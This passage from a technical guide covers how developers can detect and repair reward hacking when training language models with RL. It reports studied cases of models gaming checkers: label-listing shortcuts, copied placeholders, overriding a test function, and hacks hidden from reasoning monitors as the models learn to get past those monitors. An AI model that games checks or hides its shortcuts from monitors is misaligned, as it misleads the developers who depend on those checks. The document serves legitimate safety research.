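Any accuracy figure also depends on the extractor. The testbed's developer took 500 completions from the half-billion-parameter model and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in each. By Haiku's reading, 140 (28.0 per cent) were correct. The developer then compared three extractors with Haiku's results. In the table, precision is the share of answers an extractor marked correct that were correct, and recall is the share of the 140 correct answers that it found.

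| Extractor | What it credits | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | The last number in the output | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Lenient | The right number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Strict tag | The right number inside answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The same 500 outputs have an accuracy of 9, 27 or 38 per cent, depending on which extractor scores them. The lenient extractor accepts numbers from the working, such as a subtotal that happens to equal the answer. The last-number extractor fails when another number follows the answer, as in "3 dollars every 7 days". The strict extractor is rarely wrong when it finds a tag, but this model usually left the tags out.

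Haiku's readings can also be wrong, so the developer checked them by labelling 50 completions by hand. The labels matched Haiku's readings on 48, and on the other two the hand labels were wrong. Fifty is a small sample, but finding the final answer in a short solution is easy for a model like Haiku.

The developer should repeat this audit on outputs from the trained model, because once the model has learned to use the tags, the strict extractor will find far more of its correct answers.

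In the testbed, the most faithful extractor did not make the best reward. The developer trained one model with each extractor and tested the models on 50 problems, first with greedy decoding and Haiku as the judge, then with sampled outputs and the last-number extractor.

| Extractor used as the reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
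| Lenient | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Strict tag | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The last-number reward ranked lowest under greedy decoding. With sampled outputs it ranked second, even though the test used the same extractor as its reward. The developer read the greedy outputs and found no junk. The trained model still showed its working but made small mistakes, such as a wrong multiplication or a forgotten percentage. The suggested explanation is that GRPO trains on sampled outputs, so it can improve the typical sample without protecting the single most likely output.

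That may be right, but the greedy result is 16 correct answers against 23, from one training run. That difference is too small to recommend the lenient extractor as a reward, especially since a model could learn to exploit it by writing more numbers. The run does show that a developer shouldn't assume an extractor that measures accuracy well will also work well as a reward, because a measurement needs the right average over many prompts, while a GRPO reward needs to rank the rollouts for each prompt correctly.

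### Read the highest-scoring outputs

A random sample of outputs shows how a component usually behaves, and the outputs with the highest rewards show what behavior training is pushing it toward. A developer should read both, perhaps 50 of each, next to the untrained model's outputs for the same inputs. The one-word answer "config" is easy to spot beside the three sensible sentences that the same model wrote before training. To catch a fluent error such as "Paul Lindqvist resigned", the developer also needs to read the source article.

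Reading a sample of outputs is a poor way to rule out rare gaming. If 100 randomly chosen summaries contain no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 300 summaries in every 10,000.

Once someone reading the outputs has found a pattern, a script can count how often it appears at every checkpoint. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) call such scripts trip wires in *IFDECORATOR*. They wrote trap instructions that invite a particular shortcut and listed the forms the shortcut would take. One instruction asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives the word "title" in those brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes a format checker without writing a title, and this sets off the trip wire.

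They describe four patterns:

- copying a placeholder instead of filling it in
- writing list entries with no content
- repeating a character or word to reach a required count
- copying section markers in place of the sections

The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the output matches at least one listed pattern. During GRPO training on script-checked constraints alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate peaked at 65.74 per cent.

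The trip wires play no part in the reward, so training never pushes the model to avoid them. They can still become less reliable if the developer keeps choosing the checkpoint or recipe with the lowest hack rate, though more slowly than if they were part of the reward. They also detect only the hacks somebody has thought of, so they miss "Config", which matches none of the four patterns.

### Change what should matter

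If a component works, a relevant change in its input should change its output. To test the news summariser, the developer can swap people's roles in 100 articles, for example by having Lindqvist resign after Duarte reports the overstated receipts. The summaries should reflect the swap. A component that gets the original right and the swapped version wrong was probably relying on something other than the text, such as memorised details of the story or which person is more likely to hold office.

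For a search agent, the tester changes the retrieved text. Ma and colleagues replaced a search result with the word "content", which removes the evidence entirely. A subtler test changes one fact, such as the name of Lindqvist's university, and checks whether the agent's answer changes to match.

Sampling alone will change some answers, so this step needs a control run of the component on unchanged inputs. If 8 answers in 100 change in the control and 11 change when the key fact changes, the agent is barely using what it retrieves.

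An unchanged answer isn't always a fault. An agent that knows the capital of France should probably ignore a page that gives the wrong one. Questions about invented people and places avoid this ambiguity, because the agent can't already know the answers.

The developer should score the answers to both versions, not just count how many changed. A summariser that always reverses the roles will change its answer after every swap and be wrong both times. One that always says the first person in the article resigned will also change its answer if the swap changes who comes first.

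### Change only the surface

The opposite test keeps the substance the same. Removing bold formatting from a set of answers and scoring them again shows how much of the score came from the formatting. Zhang and colleagues exposed their judges' preferences this way. Rewording the questions tests the component instead.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the best worked example of such a test. Each task describes a set of trains, some going east and some west, and the model has to give a logical rule that explains the direction. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

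Some models answered, in effect, "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". This answer explains nothing, but it passes the usual checker, which only tests whether an answer gives every listed train its correct direction.

Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept the colours and other properties, and tested the model's original answer on the renamed task. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of labels fails because train0 no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the usual check and fails the renamed one. The model answers only once, and the tester doesn't need access to its weights or reasoning.

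The table covers the hardest 250 of the 1,000 tasks. The last column is the score the usual checker would report, which counts shortcuts as well as tasks really solved.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score from the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
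| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

The usual checker would score GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the three GPT-5 sizes, well above GPT-5. Reading the outputs would catch the plain lists of labels, but some answers were lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or car1_1", and so on through the eastbound trains. Someone skimming could easily mistake that for reasoning, but the renaming test detects it.

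#### Did the training cause it?

Helff and colleagues describe shortcut-taking as specific to RLVR-trained models, and none of the models they class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, and two of the three OLMo models produced none despite being trained with RLVR.

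Two other comparisons are more convincing. OLMo 3 32B took no shortcuts on the full set of tasks, while OLMo 3.1 32B, trained in the same way for longer, took 13. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, the rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward on the original tasks kept rising while the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

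This is clear specification gaming, though it doesn't meet the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the model's real ability levelled off instead of falling below where it started. All the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle.

Renaming works here because the rule doesn't depend on the names and a program can run it on the new ones. Renaming wouldn't expose the reversed summary, because if the developer changed both people's names throughout the article, the component could reverse the new names too, and the name checker would pass the summary again.

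### Match the repair to the symptom

Before changing anything, the developer should check how often the untrained model makes the same mistake. If training hasn't made the mistake more common, the fix may be a better model or better examples. Otherwise, the developer can use the symptom to decide where to start.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Junk passes the checker, or good answers fail it | The checker or extractor | Fix it and rescore the saved outputs |
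| Format rises, correctness is flat, and many groups have no correct rollout | The way the reward combines its parts | Restructure the reward or remove the hardest prompts |
| Every constraint passes, but the answers are empty | Nothing in the reward measures content | Add a content measure |
| One recognisable trick keeps appearing | A loophole that is hard to close | Penalise the trick |
| The held-out measure rises, then falls | Too much training on an imperfect reward | Go back to the best checkpoint |

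#### Fix the checker

Changing the checker is usually the easiest repair, and it removes the incentive to game the reward. The best evidence is Helff and colleagues' paired runs, where this change alone kept the gap near zero. Rescoring saved outputs comes first because it may show that the model could do the task all along. That was almost certainly true in the RLAR experiment, where the model scored zero on GSM8K.

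A developer can also look for flaws in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the checkers used in RLVR, including those for code and JSON tool calls, with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs. A code checker that runs only the visible tests, or accepts printed output as proof, can reward a program that doesn't do the job.

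A developer can apply a small version of this method to the summariser without special tools by writing a dozen bad outputs by hand, such as an empty summary, a copy of the whole article, a bare list of names, a summary with the two people reversed, and one name repeated fifty times. Any output that scores well exposes a flaw in the reward, which the developer can fix or cover with another measure. The method finds only the flaws that someone, or the fuzzing program, happens to test, and the model will produce many more outputs during training.

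#### Restructure the reward

When each checker works but the format reward still dominates, the problem is how the rewards are combined. A gate stops wrong answers from earning secondary rewards, and normalising each reward separately prevents one with a small weight from having a large influence. Neither fix helps if no part of the reward measures what the developer wants.

#### Add a content measure

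Guo and colleagues' second tool, IntentCheck, supplies a missing content measure for writing tasks. A language model works out what the user wanted, apart from the constraints, and decides whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 only if the response passes this check and all the others:

$$R = \text{intent} \times \text{constraints}$$

where each factor is 1 or 0. A copied placeholder fails the first factor, however well it satisfies the second.

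Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53 to 7.60 per cent. The peak hack rate of 65.74 per cent came from a harsher setup that also lacked the model-judged style and coherence criteria used in their other runs. With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, rose from 72.64 to 83.73 per cent, and its average on 12 general benchmarks went from 66.95 to 67.18. Removing IntentCheck led to a high hack rate but also an IFEval score of 90.0 per cent, higher than that of any of their finished models, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have dropped the safeguard.

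The size of the judge mattered less for hacking than for general ability. A 7-billion-parameter model in the IntentCheck role cut the hack rate substantially. But when a judge of that size did all the judging in training, the trained model's general average fell by 2.25 points.

They also conclude that a penalty for drifting from the original model can't prevent this kind of hacking, but they tested a mild penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. Yoon and colleagues' stronger penalty protected quality, but only by blocking most of the learning, so a general drift penalty looks like a poor substitute for measuring content. CALIF's likelihood bonus is an alternative that doesn't require running a judge.

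#### Penalise the behaviour

Sometimes the developer can recognise a trick but can't easily close the loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong (2025) compared ways of discouraging a known trick while training continues. Wong trained Qwen3-4B to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The environment judged each solution by calling a function named run_tests, but a deliberate loophole let the model's code replace that function with its own. Each setup used GRPO for 200 steps, with three random seeds.

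Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. Without any intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it in 79 per cent of test answers. The test drew the function name from a list of ten similar ones, so the models had not merely memorised one name.

Wong tried two ways of using a monitor, meaning anything that flags a rollout as a hack. A penalty subtracts an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer. Screening removes flagged rollouts from the update altogether. Suppose a group of eight contains two honest correct solutions, three honest failures and three hacks, and the monitor makes no mistakes. If the penalty exactly cancels what a hack earns, the advantages are:

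| Treatment | Correct (2) | Honest failure (3) | Hack (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Screening | +1.22 | −0.82 | No update |
| Penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Screening removes the reward for hacking, while the penalty makes hacking less likely. With a perfect monitor, models trained with the penalty hacked in about 0 per cent of test answers, and those trained with screening hacked in 0.9 per cent. Both groups also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised Wong, who could not fully explain it.

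Realistic monitors make mistakes, and Wong's results with them are more useful to a developer:

- A perfect monitor with 10 per cent of its verdicts flipped, used as a penalty, left an average hack rate of 15 per cent. One of the three runs had learned the hack, so the average describes none of them well.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80 per cent of the time during training. Used as a penalty it still held hacking at 0 per cent, while one of the three screening runs learned the hack.
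- Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks. As a penalty it still gave protection. As a screen it failed in two runs out of three. Either way, the models became noticeably worse at programming.

Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. But at equal monitor accuracy, screening left programming performance about 2.3 points higher than penalties did, because a penalty teaches the model to avoid good solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake, while screening only discards them.

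A penalty therefore looks like the better choice for a component with a known trick and a reasonably accurate detector. But most runs either avoided the hack completely or learned it thoroughly, and three seeds are too few to reliably estimate how often each happens. A developer who sees no hacking in one run may have been lucky. In the runs that learned the hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, which suggests that the model was also learning to get past the monitor.

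Replacing a test function is also more blatant than the tricks in most summarisers and search agents, because it leaves a definition in the code that a monitor can find. A hedged answer or a swapped name leaves no such trace. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later version of the work, adds a medical chat task in which the model can gain reward through flattery, and a biography-writing task, both of which are closer to the components considered here. Repeating such a comparison is affordable, since Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions* lists the original computing and judging costs as $7,909.

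*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* offers a method that needs no monitor. It penalises drift only in the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, leaving the response free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100 per cent, the method kept the rate under 3 per cent, with accuracy as good or better. If that holds for writing and search, the method would avoid the main drawback of the usual drift penalty, which also restrains useful learning.

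#### Keep the penalty away from the reasoning

A penalty should apply to what the component does, not to what it writes while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence for this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

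If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 per cent, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The reasoning is most useful to a developer in the third step, when it can be read alongside the highest-scoring outputs. A similar concern applies to rewards based on names in an agent's reasoning, such as E-GRPO's, because they also influence what the model learns to write there.

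#### Stop early

Stopping is the quickest repair when a good checkpoint exists. In Helff and colleagues' run with the usual checker, the model had gained most of its real ability by about step 250, so stopping there would have lost little of it and avoided most of the gap. The developer would have seen this only by tracking the score on renamed tasks, since the training reward kept rising.

The window can be much shorter. The testbed's format-only run had lost most of its accuracy by step 20, the first evaluation during training. A developer who uses an easy reward should therefore evaluate every few steps at first, and less often once the curves settle. The chosen checkpoint will score slightly too high on the questions used to choose it, so the final score should come from a separate set.

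Using an early checkpoint doesn't fix the reward. If the developer trains again with more data or a larger model, the same fault may appear at a different step, so the old stopping point won't be reliable.
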